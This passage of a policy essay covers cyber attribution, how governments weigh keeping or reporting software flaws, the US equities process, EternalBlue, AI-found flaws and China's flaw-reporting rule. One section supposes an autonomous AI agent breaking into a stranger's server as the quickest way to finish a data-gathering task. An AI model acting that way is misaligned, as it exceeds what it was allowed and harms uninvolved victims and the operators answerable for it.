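No such body exists, mainly because the governments whose evidence it would need have little reason to want it. The best evidence often comes from secret sources that a government would not want to expose to a panel. RAND's consortium would avoid government influence but would have to do without that evidence. States that are good at attribution, such as the United States, can already accuse whom they like when it suits them, and would give up that freedom to a panel that might disagree. A state that expects to be accused would reject the verdict. Russia opposed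 the 2018 decision to let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons say who had used such weapons, and has since rejected the organisation's findings against Syria. A cyber panel would probably fare worse, because its evidence would be easier to fake.

An attribution body might make accusations more credible, but it would do little for warnings, partly because it would be slow. A power company under attack needs the malicious address within hours.

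### An attack that nobody ordered

Investigators might misidentify an attacker, but they have usually assumed that someone intended the attack. A long, skilful intrusion into a power company implied a person with a purpose. Autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without a person approving each one, weaken that inference. A company might tell an agent to gather data, and the agent might break into a stranger's server because that was the quickest way to finish. The victim would see a persistent intrusion from the company's machines, even though nobody had ordered it.

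Some of the usual clues would also lose their value if an AI agent carried out the attack. When Chinese investigators blamed the NSA for hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, they relied on network addresses, the timing of the attacks, keyboard input, human error and the tools, according to SecurityWeek. The timing, keyboard input and human error are traces of people at work, but an agent doesn't need to work office hours or type on an American keyboard. *Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks* (Cui, 2025) reported that the Harbin police said there were strong signs that AI had assisted the attacks on the Games, though they still named three people.

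The problem of blame remains for deliberate misuse, and Anthropic has already named Chinese groups that misused its models. After an accident, whoever runs the AI agent may have a record of the instructions it received and the steps it took, which is better evidence than a hacking case usually offers. The record could show that nobody asked for the attack. But only the suspects could produce it, and they could alter it or might not want a rival to see how their system works. If the agent uses an open-weight model on a private machine, there may be no record.

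A government that ordered an attack has no reason to admit where it came from, but one whose company lost control of an AI agent does. The victim will otherwise assume the attack was deliberate, and an explanation is easier to believe before an accusation than after it. However, a government that did order the attack could send the same notice and blame the software. The recipient could therefore ask the sender to stop the agent at once and disclose its network addresses and the access it had gained. A guilty sender would lose that access by complying, and the victim could use the information whether or not it believed the explanation.

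## When does a state keep a software flaw secret instead of reporting it?

Blame matters less when a government warns a software maker about a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, because the warning accuses no one. But the government does give something up, since its own spies can't use the flaw once the maker fixes it.

### The calculation

Suppose a government's researchers find a flaw in an operating system that runs both its own hospitals and a rival's ministries. If they keep quiet, the government can read the ministries' files, but anyone else who finds the flaw can attack the hospitals. A government that cares only about its own interests gains from reporting when

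p × L + R > V + S

- p is the chance that, within a year, someone else finds the flaw and uses it against the government's own country.
- L is what that attack would cost the country.
- R is the goodwill or reciprocity that the report earns.
- V is the value of the intelligence that the flaw would bring in over the year.
- S is the cost of exposing sources, such as how the government came to know of the flaw.

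Suppose R and S are zero, L is 1,000 and V is 100, in any unit. The government then breaks even when p is 10%. If p is 6%, the expected loss is 60 and the government stays silent. If p is 15%, the expected loss is 150 and it reports. A few percentage points in p can change the decision, and the estimates in the two main studies differ by about that much.

A state usually earns little goodwill from a rival by reporting a software flaw. If it reports the flaw quietly, the rival doesn't know whom to thank, and if it claims the credit, it reveals what its researchers can find. In January 2020 the NSA let Microsoft publicly credit it for reporting a serious flaw in Windows, which it had not done before. But it hoped to win over security researchers and American companies, not officials in Beijing or Moscow.

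S is largest when a government learned of the flaw by catching a rival using it, because reporting it would show the rival that somebody was watching. But p is already high in that case, because at least one hostile party knows about the flaw.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND tried to measure how often a second party finds a flaw that someone already knows about. They took 207 zero-days that a group of professional researchers had collected privately over 14 years and checked how many had become public. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a flaw had a 5.7% chance of becoming public within a year and less than a 1% chance within 90 days, although 40% became public over the life of the collection. The average flaw stayed private for 6.9 years. RAND concluded that reporting a flaw might give only modest protection.

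*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software makers' own records to measure how often different parties report the same flaw. It covered more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption software OpenSSL. Of these, 12.7% had a second report from a different party. The first version, published that July, had put the rate at 15% to 20%, as the security blog Naked Security reported. The team lowered its figures in October after finding that Google's testing software had automatically generated some of the Chrome duplicates, and that others came from one person reporting the same flaw more than once.

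The table puts each rate into the example, with L at 1,000 and V at 100.

| Flaws counted | Found again within a year | Expected loss | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private collection | 5.7% | 57 | Keep |
| OpenSSL (2 of 57) | 3.5% | 35 | Keep |
| Chrome (195 of 1,798) | 10.8% | 108 | Report, narrowly |
| Firefox | 14% | 140 | Report |
| Android (77 of 352) | 21.9% | 219 | Report |
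| All four products | 12.7% | 127 | Report |

The two teams got different answers largely because they counted different things. RAND's collection held flaws that professionals had selected for use in attacks, which are probably harder to find than the average serious bug. RAND also counted a flaw only when it became public, whereas Herr and colleagues counted any flaw that two parties reported to its maker. Android's rate rose faster, reaching 13.9% after one month, when RAND's was still below 1%. RAND's sample was small, with reliable dates for only about 127 of its flaws.

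Neither study measured p. Their figures leave out discoveries that spy agencies and criminal gangs kept secret, so both could be too low. Herr and colleagues also stopped counting when the maker published a fix, and some makers don't record duplicates. Researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them, so its low rate is hard to trust.

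But many people who rediscover a flaw are harmless, and p includes only those who would use it. If half of them were hostile, the 12.7% would fall to 6.4% and the government would keep the flaw secret.

For flaws that an intelligence agency would want to keep, RAND's figure is the better starting point, since its sample looks more like an agency's stock. Trey Herr told CyberScoop in July 2017 that, if others rediscovered flaws as often as his team had found, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more closely. His team's October revision dropped an estimate of how many of the NSA's flaws others had found, because nobody outside the government knows what is in the NSA's stock.

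### How Washington decides

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which the Obama administration set up, to decide whether to keep a flaw secret or report it. Outsiders knew little about how it worked until 15 November 2017, when the White House published an unclassified charter. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to growing concern that the government was hoarding flaws, after it had lost control of hacking tools that others then used in large attacks.

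Under the charter, an agency that learns of a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA if the flaw is new and not publicly known. The secretariat passes it to an Equities Review Board, which includes the CIA and the defence, justice, homeland security, state, treasury, energy and commerce departments. Each agency has five working days to declare a stake. Agencies with a stake discuss the flaw, and the board votes if they can't agree. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the software's maker should normally be told within seven working days. Every year, the board reviews any flaw it has kept secret.

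The charter's criteria closely match the terms of the calculation. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, what harm they could do with it and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations, and considers whether the agencies could get the same information some other way. It also considers how relations with companies and other countries would change if they learned what the government knew. The charter doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so two boards could apply them to the same flaw and decide differently.

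The board can also choose an option between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. It can advise users on how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, restrict how agencies use the flaw, or tell allied governments about it in secret.

The charter allows exceptions. Flaws that officials find while responding to an incident and intend to disclose quickly skip the review. More controversially, an agreement with a foreign government or a private seller can prevent disclosure. Something similar had already happened in 2016, when the FBI paid a contractor to unlock the iPhone of a gunman who had attacked an office party in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

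The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, had campaigned for reform of what it called a "highly secretive process", and it welcomed the charter's release in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (New America, 2017). Other complaints remained, because the agency with the largest interest in keeping flaws secret runs the secretariat, and a president can rewrite the charter, which is a policy and not a law. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) argued that the process favors keeping flaws secret.

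Outsiders can't easily check that complaint. Congress began to require annual figures on the process in 2019. In the first figure it published, the government reported that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many they had kept. NSA officials have said that the agency discloses more than 90% of the flaws it finds, but even an accurate percentage would reveal little, since the few it keeps are presumably the most powerful.

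### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was the NSA's name for an attack on Windows file sharing that let an attacker run programs on a remote computer without a password. Former officials told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and that the intelligence it produced was extraordinary. Some of them had discussed whether the flaw it exploited was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft.

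In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools, and in January 2017 it advertised tools for attacking Windows. The NSA warned Microsoft, which postponed its February security updates and released a fix on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 59 days after the fix. The worm used EternalBlue to spread between computers that lacked the fix, locked their files and demanded payment. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. A British researcher largely stopped it on the first day by registering an internet address that it checked before running. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

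Russia and China also blamed the United States. President Putin said that Microsoft's managers had traced the attack to American intelligence, and that the United States had turned down a Russian proposal for a cybersecurity agreement the year before. After the worm reached some 30,000 Chinese organisations, an editorial in China Daily argued that the NSA should bear some responsibility. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to a theft of Tomahawk missiles.

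For most of those five years, the NSA could have used the calculation to defend keeping the flaw secret. V was exceptionally high, and if RAND's figure is about right, the yearly chance that someone else would find the flaw was low. But the flaw was stolen, and neither study counts theft. Once the NSA knew of the theft, p was close to 100%, and the agency told Microsoft, as the calculation recommends. By then it was too late for anyone who was slow to install the fix. A realistic p has to include the chance of theft, which grows with the number of people who work with the flaw.

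Using a flaw can also give it away. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group it called Buckeye began using a version of an NSA backdoor in March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published the original. American prosecutors have linked the group to China. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tool from traces of an NSA attack. If so, V and p are connected, because using a flaw more often gives an agency more intelligence but also gives the target more chances to capture it.

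Herr and colleagues noted that other people had already found one of the five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak, and that the software's maker had fixed it. That is 20%, but five flaws are far too few to generalise from.

WannaCry also shows that reporting a flaw doesn't prevent all of L, although the simple formula assumes it does. The fix had been available for two months, but many victims were running old or pirated copies of Windows or had not installed the update. If a report prevents only half of the loss, the 12.7% rate gives a benefit of 64 instead of 127, and the government in the example keeps the flaw secret. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, nevertheless took WannaCry and the NotPetya attack that followed in June as reminders that criminals and hostile states can exploit the flaws an agency relies on. Two American companies, FedEx and the drug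 maker Merck, each lost hundreds of millions of dollars to NotPetya.

### Telling the maker or telling the rival

When the NSA told Microsoft about EternalBlue, the fix went to Windows users everywhere, including Russian and Chinese ministries. A government that reports a flaw to the software's maker can't choose who gets the fix, so it loses V but also protects its own country.

If a government privately warns a rival, the rival learns of the flaw while it is still open everywhere else. In the earlier example, with a p of 6%, a government that keeps the flaw secret gains 100 in intelligence against an expected loss of 60, a net gain of 40. If it tells the maker and everyone installs the fix, it gains and risks nothing. If it tells only the rival, the ministries close the hole and the intelligence stops, but the hospitals are still exposed and another government knows how to attack them.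 If that raises p to 20%, the expected loss is 200. The private warning would then have to earn goodwill worth more than 240 to be better than silence.

A government that wants to protect people should therefore almost always go to the maker. There are exceptions:

- The maker has a fix ready, and the rival's power grid or hospitals need a few days to install it before the details become public.
- Only the rival uses the software, but an attack on it by a third party would hurt the sender too. A flaw in the controls of a nuclear plant near a border is an example.
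- The maker has gone out of business or refuses to act, and the rival government can order its operators to disconnect the product.

In all of these, the sender's fear of an accident outweighs its wish to spy. Without that fear, a government has little reason under this calculation to report a flaw in software that only its rival uses, because L is close to zero and V is not.

Rival states are using less of the same software. The United States has restricted Huawei's equipment and banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus programs, and China has been replacing American products in government offices. Both countries have security reasons for doing this, but as they share fewer products, fewer flaws threaten them both, and each has less reason to report the flaws it finds.

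### When models find flaws in bulk

AI models can now search software for flaws much faster than human researchers. Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic withheld the first version of its Mythos model from public release because it feared people would misuse the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have since introduced models with similar abilities. CyberScoop reported that in June 2026 the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies said they expected such abilities to become broadly available within the year, despite the companies' attempts to restrict them.

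This should raise p, because more people will be searching and many of them will be using the same models. Herr and colleagues saw something similar earlier with fuzzers, programs that feed software random data until it crashes. When Google's fuzzer and an outside researcher found the same flaw, Herr and colleagues counted it as a rediscovery, reasoning that an attacker could also run a widely available tool. Two parties who give the same model the same code would probably find more of the same flaws than two people working by hand.

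AI should also reduce V. An agency can't rely on a secret flaw for 6.9 years if somebody's model is likely to find it next month. An agency with a strong model of its own can also replace a lost flaw easily, so each one is worth less. If V in the example falls from 100 to 50, even RAND's rate of 5.7% is enough to make the government report the flaw. If p also doubles, the expected loss is more than twice the value of the intelligence.

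A serious objection to this is that reporting a flaw helps only if attackers don't have plenty of others to use instead. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla questioned in 2005 whether finding and fixing flaws did much long-term good. If models can find thousands of flaws in a product, fixing one of them barely changes the risk, and the L that a single report saves shrinks along with V. The objection fails if defenders can find nearly all the flaws in a product and fix them before attackers use them. The flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox don't settle whether the objection holds, because nobody knows how many were left.

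Much depends on how quickly flaws can be fixed. A model can write a report in minutes, but a volunteer who maintains free software may need days to check it, and users may take months to install the fix. Sending that volunteer a thousand reports mostly creates a backlog of unfixed flaws that a thief could steal. Governments that want AI to favour defenders will probably get more from paying for maintainers than from arguing about individual flaws.

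The VEP's board can discuss a few flaws a week, not a few hundred a day. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argued that the expected surge in AI-found flaws requires the United States to change how it decides which ones to retain. Daniel oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. An obvious change would be to disclose flaws by default and review only the rare ones that an agency asks to keep. The calculation supports this change if p rises and V falls as expected.

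AI companies also find flaws that no government knows about. They lose no intelligence by reporting these flaws, so they have good reason to go straight to the maker, as Anthropic did with Mozilla over Firefox. The choice is harder if the maker is Chinese, because China requires makers to pass flaw reports on to the government within two days. An American company that tells the maker is in effect also telling the Chinese government.

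### The secret cryptography findings

In late 2026 American companies found flaws that no software maker could simply fix. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. The announcement described no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the affected methods. The same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the guidance lists several common encryption methods to remove but does not describe any as broken.

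Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to move their own systems to the new cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years early.

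The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, this would be a case of rediscovery, with two teams finding the same secret within months. The dates would have been useful evidence about p, since they would show how long such a secret now lasts.

The usual routine of telling the maker and waiting for a fix doesn't work here, because nobody owns the mathematics and everyone who uses an affected method has to replace it, which can take years. An attacker could use published details against everyone who had not finished. Replacing the method also can't protect messages already recorded, and the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later. That makes V unusually high for any agency that holds such a secret, and L unusually high for its country.

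The US government took a middle course much like the one in the VEP charter, by telling the public what to do and keeping the reason secret. It gave different audiences different amounts of information:

| Audience | What it received |
|---|---|
| US government | The findings, from the companies |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Word of the discovery, through classified channels |
| Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure | A briefing, according to its chief executive |
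| Everyone else, including people in China | The public warnings |

Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's technology chief, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid but wouldn't identify the methods, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The Chinese financial news outlet Yicai carried OpenAI and Anthropic's joint statement the next morning (吕, 2026, *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明*). A Chinese bank could act on the statement as well as an American one could. It would not need to adopt American standards, since China began seeking its own post-quantum methods in 2025.

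Anthropic was much more open about a different set of results. On 30 November it published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, after showing them to the government and to outside cryptographers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an attack described in one paper would need a quantum computer and, even then, more operations than there are atoms in the universe. An attack that nobody can carry out has almost no intelligence value, so Anthropic lost little by publishing it and gained scrutiny from other experts.

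A warning without details can do harm. Soghoian worried that panic would push organisations into rushed upgrades that break important systems. People also tried to work out the secret. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's list that the discovery might be an attack on a widely used type of elliptic-curve encryption that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him much the same. Neither account is confirmed, but if they are correct, the advice gave attackers a hint about where to look.

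A recipient also has to trust a sender who shows no evidence. Soghoian noted that many cryptographers regard the NSA as a malicious actor, and a rival government has even more reason to suspect a trick. The NSA's advice is easier to accept in this case because the agency is telling its own country's most sensitive networks to follow it.

Nobody without access to classified information knows whether the NSA found these weaknesses years before the companies did. Soghoian called this the underlying question. If the NSA did find them first, it would have been choosing whether to report or keep secret flaws in the encryption that protects much of the internet, and it would no longer have been the only one to know about them once the companies found them.

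The NSA is considering rules that would give it more control over findings from AI-powered cryptography research, according to two people familiar with the plans cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) reports that the rules could require security clearances for the researchers and give the agency a "first look" at what they find, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. Soghoian described the pause as a shutdown imposed by the NSA.

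One argument for giving officials a first look is that they could stop a company from publishing something that would expose hospitals and banks before those institutions could protect themselves. But the companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Restricting only American researchers does not make a Chinese or Russian team less likely to find the same weakness.

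Giving the NSA a first look at flaws found by American laboratories would also bring the value of exploiting a flaw back into the decision about reporting it. A company that finds a flaw has no use for it except to get it fixed, but the NSA might want to use it first. A foreign bank or response team that later received a warning from an American laboratory would have to wonder how long the NSA had known about the flaw.

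## What happens when a warning reaches the rival's intelligence service?

The sender of a warning also worries that the recipient's intelligence service will use a reported flaw to attack users before they have installed a fix. American companies worry about this most with China, where the law requires flaws to be reported to the government early.

### China's two-day rule

On 12 July 2021 China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued rules on security flaws in "network products", meaning hardware and software. The rules took effect on 1 September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) lists the duties of each party the rules bind. A product's maker must verify a reported flaw immediately, repair it promptly and tell users how to protect themselves. It must also report the flaw to the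 industry ministry's sharing platform within two days. A maker that refuses to comply can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000.

People who find flaws in other companies' products generally have to wait until the maker has a fix before publishing them, and then publish the remedy at the same time. They cannot release programs for exploiting the flaws or exaggerate the danger, and during major national events they need the police ministry's approval to publish. They also cannot give undisclosed details to anyone overseas except the product's maker.

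The rules encourage but do not require these finders to report to the government. They suggest four official platforms, one of which belongs to the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

The rules' stated purpose is defensive. According to *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021), the makers' duties exist to get flaws patched promptly and to help users take precautions. The rules also forbid anyone to use flaws to endanger network security. When the ministry published a draft in 2019, technology associations asked it to follow the international standards for coordinated disclosure (DIGITALEUROPE, *Joint industry letter on Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Administrative Regulation*, 2019). The final rules still make the government one of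 the first to learn of a flaw, which those standards don't require.

### Where the reports go

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, traces what happens to a report after a maker files it. The industry ministry has to pass it to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC. Through its CNVD database, CNCERT/CC then distributes reports to partner organisations, which are supposed to build the information into security products. The partners include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau and Beijing Topsec, which Cary and Del Rosso described as a military contractor connected to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem.

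This shows how a foreign company's filing can reach an intelligence office. Cary and Del Rosso did not trace a particular flaw from a filing to an attack, and they couldn't confirm how many of the reports are visible to security companies. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can access the platform, and only between 8am and 8pm Beijing time.

The Ministry of State Security also has its own database, the similarly named CNNVD, with 151 companies in its support scheme. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 flaw researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimums for every member and got 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. These figures are quotas, and nobody outside the ministry knows how many flaws it receives.

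USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, stated as fact that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. The best public evidence of something similar comes from hacking contests. In November 2018 a researcher broke into an iPhone at China's Tianfu Cup. Before Apple released a fix in January 2019, somebody was using a nearly identical attack to spy on Uyghurs. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that files leaked years later from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, included a chat about asking the police ministry for zero-days from the contest. These cases show that reported flaws have reached attackers, but the 2018 attack came before the two-day rule.

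Microsoft reported in 2022 that China-based groups were using more zero-days, and said a likely cause was China's 2021 rule requiring companies to report software flaws to the government. But Microsoft had less than a year of data, and the groups could have found more flaws by other means.

Cary and Del Rosso also acknowledged a possible benefit: if Chinese security companies can read the ministry's reports, they can write rules to detect an attack before a fix exists, which American companies usually can't do. There is less evidence that foreign makers benefit. The CNVD's section on industrial control systems published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One foreign company that was filing its own flaws with the ministry told Cary and Del Rosso that it got no reports from others in return and was hearing about far fewer flaws from China.

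### Alibaba and Log4j

The rule's first well-known test involved Log4j, a free component that programs use to keep a record of events. It was built into thousands of products. Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, found that an attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written message. On 24 November 2021 he emailed a description and a working demonstration to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that supports Log4j.

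The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reconstructed the next few weeks in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). Apache's volunteers write their code in public, so anyone could see proposed fixes from 29 November and a test version from 6 December. On 9 December BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted about the flaw on the messaging service WeChat, with a partly obscured picture of an attack. Chen alerted Apache the same day, and Apache released the fix on 10 December, earlier than planned. Within five days of the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second.

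The industry ministry heard about the flaw on 9 December from a source other than Alibaba. Alibaba reported it to the ministry on 13 December, according to the Chinese embassy in Washington. On 22 December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-sharing partnership for six months. Alibaba Cloud said its engineer had followed industry practice but the company had not realised how serious the flaw was, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Admits It Was Slow to Report Software Bug After Beijing Rebuke*. The company promised to improve its compliance.

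Whether Alibaba broke the rules is debatable. Alibaba did not make Log4j, and South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* described the law as encouraging companies to tell the government first. But a cloud company that builds Log4j into its own services arguably has a flaw in its own product. The ministry published no explanation and did not answer the Board's question about a sanction. Other Chinese companies now have good reason to read the rule broadly, whatever its text requires.

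Global Times' *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch* (2021) gave the Chinese case for the suspension. Liu Dingding, a Beijing analyst, said regulators could have taken defensive measures if they had known first. Another analyst, Wang Zhantao, warned that other countries could have used the flaw to attack China. This is the American worry in reverse, since an American foundation had known for 15 days about a flaw in Chinese networks that the Chinese government did not know about.

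If Alibaba had met the two-day deadline, the ministry would have had the flaw by 26 November, two weeks before the fix. The Board worried about that head start, and about researchers being deterred from reporting flaws to foreign makers. But it found no confirmed hostile use of the flaw before 9 December, even after examining classified information. The only earlier activity, at the start of December, looked like someone testing Chen's demonstration. The Board thought BoundaryX, or someone connected to it, might have worked out the flaw from Apache's public test version, but could not verify this. If so, the flaw became known through Apache's work on the fix, without any government's involvement.

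### The altered dates

Recorded Future, an American security company whose early investors included the CIA's venture capital arm, compared the state security ministry's vulnerability database, the CNNVD, with its American equivalent, the National Vulnerability Database. Its report, *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, covered 17,940 flaws that became public between September 2015 and September 2017 and appeared in both. The Chinese database was usually quicker, taking 13 days on average to list a flaw, against 33 for the American one.

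The researchers then found 268 exceptions, flaws that the American database listed within six days and the Chinese one only after more than 28. About 43% of these were high-severity, compared with roughly a third of all flaws, and they put the odds of such a gap arising by chance at 0.016%. They concluded that the ministry was probably holding back serious flaws while it considered using them.

For example, the Chinese database listed a Microsoft Office flaw 57 days after its disclosure. In the meantime, a suspected Chinese group used it against financial analysts in Russia and Central Asia. But Microsoft had already announced the flaw and released a fix, so the delay could only have hurt people who relied on the Chinese listing.

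A second test in the study is weaker than it looks. It covered 32 flaws that Chinese-linked malware had exploited. The American database listed 31 of them first, although the Chinese one was first for 43% of flaws overall. But the Chinese database had listed 30 of the 32 within six days. The American database also came first for 11 of 13 flaws linked to NSA malware, which suggests that it lists flaws faster when attackers are using them.

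The Chinese database's later changes are harder to explain innocently than the delays. When the researchers checked it again in early 2018, its operators had changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268 exceptions. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reports that the new dates were 57 days earlier on average, which erased the delays. The operators had also backdated 72 of 75 newer exceptions that the company had not yet publicly identified. The researchers found no changes in a sample of ordinary entries.

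Someone had therefore repeated the analysis and rewritten the record to hide its result. Recorded Future called this a tacit admission that the ministry screened flaws for use in attacks. The rewriting is evidence that the delays embarrassed somebody, but an office that was merely slow with serious flaws might also have changed the record after being caught.

### Microsoft's early warnings

While Beijing was collecting flaw reports by law, Microsoft was voluntarily giving some to Chinese companies. In 2008 it set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security companies details of flaws before a fix comes out, so that their products can block attacks by the time hackers start studying the fix. By 2021 MAPP had about 80 members, around ten of them Chinese.

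Only one Chinese member is known to have broken the rules. On 13 March 2012 Microsoft fixed a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely, and within days a program exploiting it appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had found the flaw, recognised data in it that he had written for his own report. In May Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies for breaching its confidentiality agreement. It did not accuse the Chinese government of involvement.

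The programme came under suspicion again in 2021, after attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers. Attackers were exploiting flaws in the servers by early January, and Microsoft didn't send details to its partners until 23 February, so a leak of those details can't have started the campaign. But around 28 February, two days before Microsoft released a fix, several groups began attacking on a much larger scale. Some of their tools resembled the demonstration code that Microsoft had given to partners. Microsoft investigated and has not publicly identified a leak. The first attackers may instead have passed their tools to others. The US and its allies later blamed the attacks on hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and China denied the accusation.

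The third case concerned SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. A Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on it at a contest in Berlin in May 2025. Microsoft began telling partners about the flaw on 24 June and released a fix on 8 July, but attacks had started on 7 July and the fix was incomplete. The attackers broke into more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. Dustin Childs, whose team at the security company Trend Micro ran the contest, thought the attackers had most likely learned of the flaw through a leak from the partner programme. The timing fits, but nobody has shown which partner leaked, if any did. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported that Microsoft engineers in China maintained SharePoint, which could be another route for a leak. China's embassy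 in Washington said the country opposed hacking and objected to accusations made without solid evidence.

In August 2025 Microsoft stopped sending demonstration code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those partners now get a written description at the same time as the fix. Microsoft didn't have to prove that anyone had leaked information, because it based the restriction on the laws its partners must obey.

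### Western agencies get early reports too

In June 2013 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft told American intelligence agencies about flaws before releasing fixes. Microsoft said this gave the government an early start on protecting itself, which is close to what Beijing says about its own rule. The Cyber Safety Review Board recorded that during the Log4j emergency, companies gave CISA 17 analyses days before publishing them. Some of what they sent never became public.

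Those American arrangements are voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 makes reporting compulsory from September 2026. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting must be reported within 24 hours. This deadline is shorter than China's but applies to a much narrower set of flaws, and a national response team can delay passing on a report that is too sensitive. Dozens of security experts objected to the draft, warning that governments could misuse the reports or thieves could steal them.

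Companies have also given China access to source code without a reporting law requiring it. According to *Microsoft in China*, Microsoft has shared Windows and Office source code since 2003 with the evaluation centre that runs the CNNVD.

The legal difference matters more to a company deciding whether to file than to a foreign government judging the risk. The NSA helps decide which flaws the United States keeps secret, so a Chinese sender would be sensible to assume that a flaw reported to an American agency could reach the NSA.

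### Four ways to limit abuse

*Staggered release* gives the details first to those who most need them or seem least likely to leak them. Japan already does this at home, and its government-backed reporting scheme was studying a wider priority service, according to Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (2024). Each early recipient adds risk, though. If 80 partners each have an independent 1% chance of leaking a flaw, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or 55%. Excluding ten of them only lowers it to 51%. If those ten each have a 10% chance instead, excluding them lowers the total from 83% to 51%. Removing the Chinese partners therefore helps a lot only if they are much more likely to leak than the others.

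Sharing detection rules instead of working exploits lets a defender recognize an attack on the network without being given the means to carry it out. A skilled recipient can still work backwards from the rule to the attack, so this mainly delays misuse, and AI models that write exploits are shortening the delay. Even in 2022, attackers needed only 48 hours to turn a VMware software update into an attack, according to a CISA directive.

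*Simultaneous publication* gives nobody a head start. It suits software like Log4j, which Apache's volunteers couldn't repair in secret. The Board suggested that such projects publish a warning together with the code for the fix. But this leaves slow users exposed. One company saw scanning for the Log4j flaw jump within two hours of publication, while many organisations were still trying to find out where they used the software.

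The safest option is to share only what is useless to an attacker. The Traffic Light Protocol, as repeated in TWCERT/CC's 2025 disclosure policy, allows a message to be shared without limits when it carries little or no foreseeable risk of misuse. A list of affected products usually meets this test, as does advice to disconnect a machine. But the recipient has to trust that the threat is real, as with the NSA's advice on cryptography.

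China's rules for private researchers already ban them from releasing exploit programs and require them to publish a remedy alongside any flaw they disclose. Microsoft now applies similar terms to its Chinese partners. Two governments could agree on those terms without either adopting a foreign principle. The sticking point would be whether their own agencies also had to wait for the remedy.

### When the warning describes a jailbreak

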